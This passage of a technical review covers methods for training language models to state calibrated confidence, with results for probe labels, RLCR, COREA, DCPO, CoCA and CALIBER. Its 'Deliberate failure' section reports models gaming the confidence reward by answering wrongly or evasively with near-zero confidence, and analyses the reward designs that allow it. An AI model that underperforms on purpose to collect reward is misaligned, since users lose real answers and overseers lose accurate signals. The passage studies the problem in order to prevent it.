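Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, did without an answer key. They sampled several responses to each training question and asked the model after each one whether the answer was correct. The model's probability of replying "Yes" gives each response i a weight c_i, and the label for an answer y is its share of the total weight:

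label(y) = Σ_{i: y_i = y} c_i / Σ_i c_i

If seven responses give 42 with a weight of 0.6 each and three give 17 with a weight of 0.9 each, the label for 42 is 4.2/6.9, or about 0.61, whereas the unweighted agreement rate is 0.7. The target is therefore weighted agreement, not μ or correctness. If the model repeats a wrong answer and also tends to rate it as correct, the weights make the label worse.

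The loss has two parts:

L = Σ SmoothL1(P(Yes | x, y), label(y)) − ω Σ_{label(y) > η} log P(y | x)

SmoothL1 is a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones. At its usual setting, it switches at a difference of 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than that, so SmoothL1 is half the squared error here, and the best output is the average label. The second part of the loss, weighted by ω, trains the model to reproduce responses whose label is above a threshold η. Huang and colleagues added it to protect the model's reasoning, but it also reinforces any wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

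The confidence is still the probability of "Yes", not a number in the text. Using it requires an extra question and an interface that reveals token probabilities, so the method does not fully solve the access problem.

The training data came from 2,000 questions in each of nine datasets of mathematics, science and general reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.038 on GSM8K and from 0.280 to 0.102 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ECE barely changed (0.055 to 0.050), and AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.769.

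Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.874 to 0.169, but much of the gain may come from the model learning to use the expected reply. The original model was right on 89% of the questions, so an ECE of 0.874 means that its probability of "Yes" was almost always close to zero. The only reasoning model in the experiment, the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, did poorly on GSM8K. Its ECE was still 0.400 after training, and its AUROC fell from 0.643 to 0.556.

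### Training a reasoning model on a probe's scores

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to generate the labels. They worked with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and factual questions from TriviaQA.

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts whether a response is right from the activations at the last token before the answer, when the trace is already complete. Xi and colleagues used responses to 10,000 questions with known answers.
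2. Sample 20 responses to each of 15,000 training questions. Each response contains a trace, an answer and a stated confidence from 1 to 100.
3. Score every response with the probe and replace the stated confidence with that score, both after the answer and wherever the trace mentions a confidence.
4. Have a separate language model check that the wording still fits the number, and keep one consistent response per question. This removes traces that say "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
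5. Fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these responses with cross-entropy. For Qwen, the loss gives extra weight to the tokens of the final score.

In one of the edited traces, the model answers a question about the first UK city to be European City of Culture. It wrongly chose York, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the method changed the confidence to 66 and kept the rest of the text. The wrong answer stays in the training data because the method doesn't change answers.

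The table gives Qwen's results on TriviaQA test questions. Xi and colleagues also used the same procedure to train versions with other labels, and ran ConfTuner on the same model.

| Source of the stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| Original model with isotonic regression | 72.9% | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 |
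| Trained on success rates | 75.0% | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.119 |
| Trained on agreement rates | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.116 |
| ConfTuner | 73.7% | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.100 |
| Trained on probe scores | 74.9% | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.092 |
| Trained on average probe score per question | 74.7% | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.090 |

On these familiar questions, isotonic regression on the original model's stated confidence gives an ECE as low as any of the training methods. The advantage of fine-tuning here is that it improves the ranking, which isotonic regression can't do. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.825 to 0.928, close to the probe's 0.948. It raised Ministral's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.887 and lowered its ECE from 0.247 to 0.029. The gains came from the labels, since training Qwen on the same kind of responses with their original confidence left ECE at 0.159 and AUROC at 0.814.

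Probe scores were better labels than success rates, even though they estimated true accuracy less closely. On held-out samples from Qwen's training questions, the typical error was 0.187 for the average probe score over ten responses and 0.077 for a success rate from ten responses. Xi and colleagues suggest that probe scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the activations. Success rates also vary for reasons that aren't reflected in the activations, and a model can only memorise that variation question by question. Consistent with this, the model trained on probe scores reproduced its own training labels more closely (correlation 0.92) than the model trained on success rates (0.86).

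The cross-entropy loss may also contribute, because it tends to make the model write a common label instead of the average one. Success rates are often extreme. The success rate was at least 0.95 for 57.5% of Qwen's training questions, while the average probe score was that high for 41.6%. A probe's output already approximates an average over similar questions, so its most common value and its mean should be closer together. Xi and colleagues tested the effect of extreme values by keeping the order of the success-rate labels but giving them the probe scores' distribution. This lowered ECE from 0.096 to 0.047 and hardly changed AUROC. The reverse combination, with the probe's order and the success rates' distribution, had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.905. Both the order and the values of the probe's scores therefore helped. Xi and colleagues did not try training on success rates with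 a loss like ConfTuner's, which would show how much of the difference comes from cross-entropy.

### Marginal accuracy in the place of an answer's confidence

Xi and colleagues fitted the probe to the correctness of individual responses, so its score is formally a confidence in one answer, but in practice it mostly estimates μ. On TriviaQA questions where Qwen gave both right and wrong answers, the probe separated right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only 0.743. The method also checks responses in order of how close their score is to the question's average, and usually keeps the first or second. For Qwen, the resulting labels correlated at 0.987 with the question's average score.

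The variant in the last row of the table uses that average, an estimate of μ, as the label for every response. It did slightly better than the original method for Qwen and about equally well for Ministral. But the estimate is for the original model at a temperature of 1.5, and Xi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model at 0.6.

A reader may mistake this number for the probability that the answer beside it is right. Suppose again that the model answers 42 on seven attempts and 17 on three, and that 42 is right. A model that has learned μ perfectly would write "42, 70" on some attempts and "17, 70" on others. The 70 is the model's chance of success on this question, but next to 17 it looks like a 70% probability that 17 is right. Read that way, the two confidences add up to 140%, although the total can't exceed 100% because the two answers can't both be right. Xi and colleagues found that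 such totals for Qwen on TriviaQA averaged 229% for the original model and 138% after training on probe scores.

The training also does not remove confident mistakes. In a version of the experiment on MMLU, Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, every source of confidence, including the probe, averaged between 0.65 and 0.89.

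### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

Selecting the wrong training examples can ruin the labels. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this kind of training on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Cacioli registered the procedure and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data.

Before fine-tuning, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of TriviaQA questions, and its AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten responses to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and converted the number of right answers into a label that estimated μ, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by this label.

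Under the plan, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. This filter removed 893 questions, which had nearly all of the low-confidence labels, and left 1,107. The remaining labels were mostly 95%, so the model could get a low loss by writing 95% for every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which met the registered condition for stopping.

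Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same answers with shuffled labels stayed at 0.501. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Of the training questions, 963 had ten right answers and 729 had none, so most labels were at one of the two extremes. Training on such labels with cross-entropy and then always picking the most likely token would reduce the output to a choice between two values.

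Answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those with 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Average stated confidence was therefore almost equal to average accuracy, but ECE was about 0.18 because both values were too extreme. Isotonic regression could replace them with roughly 77% and 22%. A linear probe on the original model reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, so the fine-tuned model's stated confidence did not capture all the information in the original model's activations.

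Accuracy on TriviaQA also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The fine-tuning itself seems to have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers in the unfiltered training set, since accuracy had fallen by about the same amount, 7.6 points, when the filter removed those answers. Perhaps accuracy fell because the fine-tuning trained a small model on short answers, with settings that Cacioli had fixed in advance and did not tune.

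The figure of 0.774 needs replication, because the study covers one small model with one training run per condition, and the successful version was exploratory. The study's explanation for the first failure is convincing, since a model can't learn when to report low confidence from labels that are almost all high. A follow-up by Cacioli, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), replaces the counts with a probe's continuous scores, which should avoid training on labels that are mostly at the two extremes.

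### Changed answers and longer working

Training a model to state its confidence can also change its answers. Accuracy fell in the experiments by Hager and colleagues and by Cacioli. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose by three points under Self-Calibration, which trains on the model's own high-confidence answers. Qwen gained two points in the experiment by Xi and colleagues, but the gain came from starting with the base model, since it also appeared when the training labels were the original stated confidences.

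Wrong answers in the training set can add to the problem. When Hager and colleagues raised the maximum number of wrong answers per question from zero to three for a small model, Instruct-T5, AUROC increased from 0.723 to 0.757, but accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. Leaving wrong answers out risks losing the low-confidence labels, as happened with Gemma. One solution is to compute the loss only on the confidence tokens, so that the model sees its own wrong answers but isn't trained to write them.

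Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They sampled ten responses to each training question from GSM8K and used the success rate as the label, so the target is μ even though the model states its confidence after answering. They trained low-rank adapters on about 750 questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECE fell from 0.193 to 0.055 and AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.677.

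The reasoning changed even though the loss did not cover it. The average length of Llama's responses grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and the share containing some form of self-checking, such as recalculating a result, rose from less than 1.5% to 20%. Responses with the lowest confidence were nearly five times as long as the original model's average. That comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because hard questions tend to need longer working, but question difficulty can't explain the increase in the overall average. Some low-confidence responses got stuck in long, repetitive loops.

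Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. With about 1,320 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so some of the gain may be chance. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, accuracy was 69.2% and the average length 239 tokens, both close to the original model's, so the longer working seems to depend on labels that match the questions. ECE with random labels was still roughly half the original model's and only about 0.05 higher than with correct labels. Much of the improvement in ECE could come from learning to be less confident in general. *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026), a later paper by the same group, also reports self-checking and confidence-dependent length in reasoning tasks.

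For a predictor of μ, this side effect is awkward even when it helps, because more careful checking on hard questions can make their labels stale. Jang and colleagues tested an optional penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour:

L_total = L_confidence + λ Σ_t KL(p_new || p_original)

The sum runs over the tokens of the trace and the answer, and KL divergence measures how far the new token probabilities are from the original ones. Training worked without the penalty when the model stated its confidence after answering. When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below the original model's even with the penalty, and fell sharply without it.

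### Final scores that contradict the trace

A reasoning model may state a confidence in its reasoning trace before it gives its final number. Training only the final number can then make the two inconsistent. In one typical case, Xi and colleagues found that a Qwen3-14B model trained with ConfTuner ended its trace with a confidence of about 60% and then gave a final score of 20.

About 22% of the ConfTuner model's responses stated a confidence in the trace as well as at the end. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of these (about 6% of all its responses), compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores. Li and colleagues designed ConfTuner for models that answer without a long trace, so the problem comes from applying it to reasoning models, not from its loss.

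The final score is probably the better estimate in such cases, since ConfTuner reduced the model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.048. But someone reading the trace can't tell which number to believe. Training on probe scores avoids the conflict because it rewrites both numbers and discards traces whose wording doesn't fit. This makes the text consistent, but it doesn't mean that the reasoning in the trace produced the number, since the number in the training data came from the probe after the reasoning was written.

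## Should reinforcement learning reward confidence before or after reasoning?

Fixed labels can become outdated as the model changes during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning avoids this by repeatedly having the model answer questions, grading the answers and updating the model. Developers already train reasoning models this way on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of N responses to each question and gives each response a reward r_i, typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes an advantage for each response:

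A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The mean of a group's 0/1 rewards is its success rate, p̂, which estimates μ for the current model. Ordinary training uses p̂ only as a baseline for computing each response's advantage. The update then makes the response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A developer can also use p̂ as a label for confidence without drawing more samples. The label is noisy, with a standard error of 0.16 for a group of 8 and 0.08 for a group of 32 when μ = 0.7, but it is correct on average and reflects changes in the model's accuracy during training.

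Reinforcement learning without a reward for confidence tends to make models overconfident, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sure answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it solved only about 40% of the problems.

### Four ways to reward confidence

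Four methods add a confidence reward, and they differ in where the model states its confidence and in what they score it against.

| Method | Position of confidence | Target | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After the answer | Correctness of that answer | Squared |
| COREA | After the answer | Group success rate | Absolute |
| DCPO | After the answer | Half correctness, half group success rate | Absolute |
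| CoCA | Before reasoning | Group success rate | Squared |

RLCR comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence q. If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = C − (q − C)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states confidence q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

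Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which lacked some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. On the standard test questions, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.10 compared with 0.26. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained on the ordinary model's graded answers, had the same ECE as RLCR on mathematics and ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC after a warm-up on 500 uncertainty analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *RL-ARC* (2026) also rewards confidence stated during the reasoning, which might prevent contradictions between the reasoning and the final confidence like those Xi and colleagues found with ConfTuner.

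In the COREA system, a small model passes questions to a larger one when the small model's confidence is low. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model with the reward −|q − p̂|, alongside rewards for correctness and format, in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*. A predictor trained with absolute error learns to output 0 or 1 if the label is a single outcome, but the group success rate p̂ is usually close to μ, so intermediate values can earn the highest reward.

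They also tried both targets with three error measures. The results are averages over six datasets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

| Error measure | ECE, group target | ECE, own correctness | AUROC, group target | AUROC, own correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Squared | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Log loss | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

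When a confidence stated after the answer was scored against that answer, squared error and log loss, which are proper scoring rules, worked better than absolute error, which is not one. This matches theory, but the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 0.31 result comes from stopping an unstable run at a bad moment. ECE also varied between 0.10 and 0.17, with no consistent trend, when only the group size changed, from 4 to 32 responses.

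DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, scores the confidence against a blend:

target = λp̂ + (1 − λ)C, with λ = 0.5

If the group success rate is 0.7, the blended target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The blend is less noisy than the answer's own correctness, but a model trained on it can't learn to state a confidence near 0 or 1 on such a question. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, ECE was 0.138 with own correctness alone, 0.128 with the blend and 0.209 with the group rate alone. Two of the five are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and they account for most of the group rate's high average. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the group rate had the lowest ECE, at 0.038, against 0.049 for the blend and 0.068 for own correctness.

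DCPO also computes separate advantages for correctness and confidence, and applies each only to the corresponding tokens. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals otherwise conflict. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, an update that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, even when the model is already overconfident. Without the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. The conflict was smaller or absent in other experiments. RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA, and in the COREA experiments, training with a confidence reward gave slightly higher accuracy than training without it (67.8% against 66.9%).

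CoCA is the only one of the four designed to predict μ before the model starts reasoning. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ConfTuner's) has the model state its confidence as a number, s, then write its working and answer. The reward for the stated confidence is −(s − p̂)². Like DCPO, CoCA keeps the advantages for confidence and correctness separate.

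### Deliberate failure

A model can be perfectly calibrated under either target by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

Li and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model for correctness and then continued with the confidence reward alone. The confidence reward rose while the responses shrank to almost nothing. When asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, a routine exercise, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

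A reward for correctness counters this, but only if it is large enough relative to the confidence penalty. Damani and colleagues proved that, for an answer worth λ when right and a proper scoring rule S(q, C), the model never gains by choosing a less likely answer as long as

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For squared error the left side is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so RLCR's λ = 1 is just enough. Under log loss, the left side has no upper limit as p approaches zero. With λ = 1, the expected reward is then

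p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Under log loss, the expected reward is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong and negative when the chance of success is between zero and about 0.65. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would therefore earn less than a deliberate failure. Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem in a small guessing game with five options, where training with log loss led the model to give an invalid answer with zero confidence instead of guessing.

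Squared error still causes a weaker version of the problem. The expected reward is p², so raising p from 0.01 to 0.11 adds 0.012, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would rise by 0.10 in both cases. RLCR may therefore do little to improve a model on questions it rarely solves. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, the model trained with RLCR matched the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH-500, but it solved 32.8% of AIME 2024, compared with at least 40% for the ordinary model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gap could also be due to chance.

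Training can collapse to a single behavior even when the reward ranks outcomes correctly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a maze-solving program a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for retreating to a safe square. With standard algorithms, the program soon learned to retreat every time.

### CALIBER's two estimates

CALIBER, from the company Cohere's research lab, asks for confidence both before and after reasoning. The model writes a pre-answer confidence, then its reasoning trace and answer, and finally a post-answer confidence, each between its own pair of tags. Finlay and colleagues sample 32 responses per question and give each response the sum of four rewards:

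R = C + F + [1 − (s_pre − p̂)²] + [1 − (s_post − C)²]

F is 1 if the response follows the format. Otherwise, the response gets none of the other rewards. The reward scores the pre-answer confidence against the group success rate and the post-answer confidence against whether that response's own answer is correct.

The reward for correctness, C, makes honest attempts worthwhile. If a question has μ = 0.7 and a model states 0.7 both times, its expected reward without C is 3 − 0.21 = 2.79, ignoring the sampling noise in p̂. A model that always fails on purpose and states zero would get 3. Including C raises the honest model's reward to 3.49 and leaves the other at 3. In general, the honest model gets 3 + μ², so its advantage is only 0.01 at μ = 0.1.

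Training on all four rewards from the start made the pre-answer estimates collapse to a few values, and they never recovered. GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same question, and all 32 responses share the same p̂. Suppose p̂ is 0.7 and two responses begin with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85. Their pre-answer rewards differ by 0.0175. If both end with a confidence of 0.9 but only one is right, their other rewards differ by 1.8 in total, about a hundred times as much. Whether an update makes "0.85" more likely then depends almost entirely on which response happened to be right.

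Finlay and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up that uses only the format and pre-answer rewards. It takes 400 of the 500 training steps for their 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for the 30-billion-parameter one. The warm-up doesn't reward correctness, so it risks the same deliberate failure as CoCA's confidence-only stage. It seems to have done no lasting damage, since the 7B model's accuracy rose from 76.1% before training to 78.0% after. Separate advantages like CoCA's are another way to protect the weak signal, but CALIBER leaves them out to keep its comparison with other methods simple.

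Both models were trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind. "Lite" marks a simplified version of an earlier method that uses squared error and one advantage for the whole response.

| Method | 7B ECE | 7B Brier | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B Brier | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
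| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

At 7B, CALIBER was the best on all three measures, with an ECE less than half that of the next-best method. Its accuracy was about one point below that of the model trained only for correctness.

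At 30B, CALIBER and CoCA-lite had almost the same ECE (0.022 and 0.023), but CoCA-lite's AUROC was only 0.508, so its confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. CoCA-lite was right 82.8% of the time, and its Brier score was about the 0.142 it would have gotten by reporting 0.828 for every question. Its confidence probably collapsed in the way described above, since CoCA-lite lacks the original CoCA's separate advantages and the paper describes a warm-up only for CALIBER. CoCA-lite's results are therefore a poor guide to how well the original CoCA works.

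RLCR is the stronger competitor to CALIBER at 30B. It had a better Brier score and AUROC, and slightly higher accuracy (82.6% against 81.7%). Its ECE was worse by only 0.007. A difference that small means little because Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 1,000 problems on which they report results. The in-domain evidence for a second estimate therefore comes mainly from the 7B model.

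### Does the target have to match the position?

Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence stated before an answer must be trained to predict the group success rate, while confidence stated after an answer must be trained to predict whether that answer is correct. Their argument is much stronger for confidence stated after the answer.

When a model states its confidence before reasoning, squared error trains it toward the same number whether the target is the response's own correctness or the group's success rate, just as a probe learns the same number from single outcomes or success rates. The group rate only reduces the noise, but it does so by a lot. If μ = 0.7 and the target is the response's own correctness, a response that states 0.7 is penalized 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. Stating 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers the average penalty by only 0.01, so a small group of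 responses gives little evidence about which confidence was better.

The choice can also affect the answers if one advantage covers the whole response. Scoring confidence against a response's own correctness penalises uncertainty even when the stated confidence is perfect, because the variance of correctness, μ(1 − μ), remains. If CALIBER used own correctness for both of its estimates, the expected reward for an honest attempt would be 3 + μ − 2μ(1 − μ). This is less than 3 whenever μ is below 0.5, so the model would earn more reward by deliberately failing every question that it usually gets wrong. Using the group rate for one of the estimates avoids this.

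If a model states its confidence after the answer and is trained on that answer's own correctness, it learns to state the probability that the answer is right, given the trace. Training on the group rate instead teaches it to estimate μ, because the response's own result is only one of the 32 in the average. In the earlier example with two kinds of trace, a model trained on the group rate should state 0.65 after both kinds, even if it can tell them apart, and so lose the advantage of reading the trace.

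That is a serious fault in a number meant to help someone decide whether to accept an answer, but not in an estimate of μ. A trace can also show how hard the question is, so a post-answer confidence trained on the group rate might predict μ better than any pre-answer one, though it requires generating a full attempt.

In practice, the group target did little harm to post-answer confidence. COREA-lite had a higher AUROC than RLCR at 7B (0.793 against 0.753) and a slightly lower one at 30B (0.787 against 0.807). This may be partly because the tests used a temperature of 0.3, which pushes μ towards 0 or 1. A good estimate of μ is then also a good estimate of whether a particular answer is right.

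Finlay and colleagues tested the matching directly by training a version of CALIBER with the targets swapped. At 7B, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE (0.024 against 0.028) and Brier score (0.126 against 0.130), but CALIBER had a higher AUROC (0.806 against 0.790). At 30B, CALIBER was clearly better, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.087, a Brier score of 0.115 against 0.127 and an AUROC of 0.797 against 0.739. CALIBER also had the lower ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets at both sizes.

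The 30B comparison is flawed because CALIBER and the swapped version followed different training schedules at the size where matching appears to help. The swapped version trained for 400 steps on the COREA-lite rewards and then 100 on the full set. CALIBER had the same split at 7B, but at 30B it had 100 steps of warm-up and 400 on the full set. Like the swapped version, COREA-lite scores its post-answer confidence against the group rate, yet its ECE of 0.039 and AUROC of 0.787 at 30B were much closer to CALIBER's results than to the swapped version's. The mismatched post-answer target alone therefore can't explain why the swapped version did so badly.

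### How good are the pre-answer estimates?

All of CALIBER's scores above are for its post-answer confidence, so they say little about how well the model predicts marginal accuracy. The swapped experiment has the same limitation, because it never scores the pre-answer number under either target. The only pre-answer results are in an appendix, which gives the average confidence for right and wrong answers. On the mathematics problems they were:

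| Model | Before, right answers | Before, wrong answers | After, right answers | After, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.785 | 0.626 | 0.835 | 0.545 |
| 30B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.868 | 0.646 |

If a confidence s is calibrated and average accuracy is m, the gap between its averages for right and wrong answers is

Var(s) / (m(1 − m))

The gap is the share of the variance in correctness that the confidence explains. When the models state their confidence after the answer, the gap is 0.29 for the 7B model and 0.22 for the 30B model. These figures roughly agree with the Brier scores, which are 24% and 23% lower than they would be if each model always reported its average accuracy.

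When the 7B model gives its confidence before the answer, its gap is 0.16, and its average confidence of 0.75 is close to its accuracy of 0.78. The model seems to have learned a useful estimate of μ, though we can't tell from averages whether the estimate is calibrated across its range.

The 30B model's gap is only 0.02. Its pre-answer confidence averaged about 0.93 while its accuracy was 0.82, so its ECE must have been at least 0.11, five times the published post-answer figure. On SimpleQA, where it answered about 5% of questions correctly, its pre-answer confidence averaged 0.88. The confidences might rank questions well within a narrow range, but the paper gives no AUROC for them. Perhaps the 400 steps on all four rewards undid what the model had learned in the warm-up, since the 7B model had only 100 such steps.

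CoCA provides better evidence because Li and colleagues scored the confidence number that the model gave before answering. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and compared CoCA with a small neural-network probe on models trained only for correctness. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and two AIME competitions.

| Model size | AUROC, CoCA | AUROC, probe | ECE, CoCA | ECE, probe | Brier, CoCA | Brier, probe |
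|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 7B | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

CoCA had a slightly lower ECE and Brier score at every size, but at 7B the probe ranked questions much better. The AUROC figures are unreliable because half of each average comes from competitions with 30 problems, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. CoCA's models were also about two points less accurate than the probed models. On familiar mathematics, then, reinforcement learning can teach a model to state a reasonable estimate of μ before it starts reasoning, but that estimate is not clearly better than one a probe can extract after ordinary training.

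Stating confidence after the answer ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably on the same mathematics benchmarks. In a separate comparison on the 7B model, RLCR, which states confidence after the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.85, while CoCA, which states it before, reached 0.73. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a confidence stated before the answer can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

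## Do the predictions hold up in unfamiliar domains?

Most of the results so far come from test questions that closely resemble the training questions, but real users will also ask questions unlike any in the training data. A new dataset in the same subject, such as competition problems after school mathematics, is a fairly mild change. A new subject or kind of task, such as arithmetic after trivia or summaries after short answers, is a larger one. The model can also change while the questions stay the same, through a new version, a different temperature or a longer reasoning budget.

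### Keeping the ranking but losing the calibration

Suppose a predictor assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half of a model's answers and 0.7 to the other half, and that in the training domain 90% of the first half and 70% of the second are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. In a new domain the predictor uses the same two values equally often, but only 55% and 25% of the answers are right, so accuracy is 0.4. The predictor separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both domains, with an AUROC of 0.66. But its ECE rises from 0 to 0.4, and someone who relies on it in the new domain will expect twice as many right answers as they get.

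AUROC misses this failure entirely. ECE and the Brier score detect it, but they don't show whether the ranking survived. For Brier scores against μ, it helps to have a yardstick. Imagine a predictor that has learned nothing except the average accuracy in its training domain, m, and reports m for every new question. If the average accuracy on the new questions is μ̄, its error is

(m − μ̄)² + Var(μ)

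A transferred predictor has to beat this figure before its score is evidence that anything else carried over.

### Probes on new datasets and subjects

Yang and colleagues tested each probe on all seven of their benchmarks. The table gives the Brier error against measured μ for some of them.

| Tested on | Trained on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | MATH | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
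| MATH | GSM8K | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| MATH | TriviaQA | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.028 |
| SimpleQA | SimpleQA | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| SimpleQA | TriviaQA | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.089 |
| SimpleQA | GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.426 | 0.569 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.216 | 0.257 |

Transfer within mathematics looks good partly because Olmo's average accuracy is similar on GSM8K (93%) and MATH (90%). A probe that reported 0.93 for every question would do fairly well on both. The GSM8K probe has an error of 0.050 on MATH, but so does Olmo's recalibrated stated confidence, which hardly ranks the MATH questions at all. The probe's low error therefore doesn't show that it can tell hard MATH problems from easy ones.

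Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because its accuracy falls from 83% on MATH to 21% on recent AIME competitions. A probe that predicted 0.83 for every AIME problem would have an error of at least 0.38. The probe trained on MATH had an error of 0.077, close to the 0.058 of a probe trained on older AIME problems, so it must have predicted much lower accuracy on AIME than on MATH.

Probes transferred from one factual dataset, TriviaQA, to another, SimpleQA, but not in reverse. Olmo answers 49% of TriviaQA correctly and 2% of SimpleQA, so always predicting 0.49 on SimpleQA would give an error of at least 0.22. The TriviaQA probe's error there was 0.040. But probes trained on SimpleQA did worse on TriviaQA than random numbers between 0 and 1, which give an error of 0.26 to 0.29. The models get only 2% to 4% of SimpleQA right, so these probes had few correct answers to learn from, and training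 strongly favored low predictions on every question.

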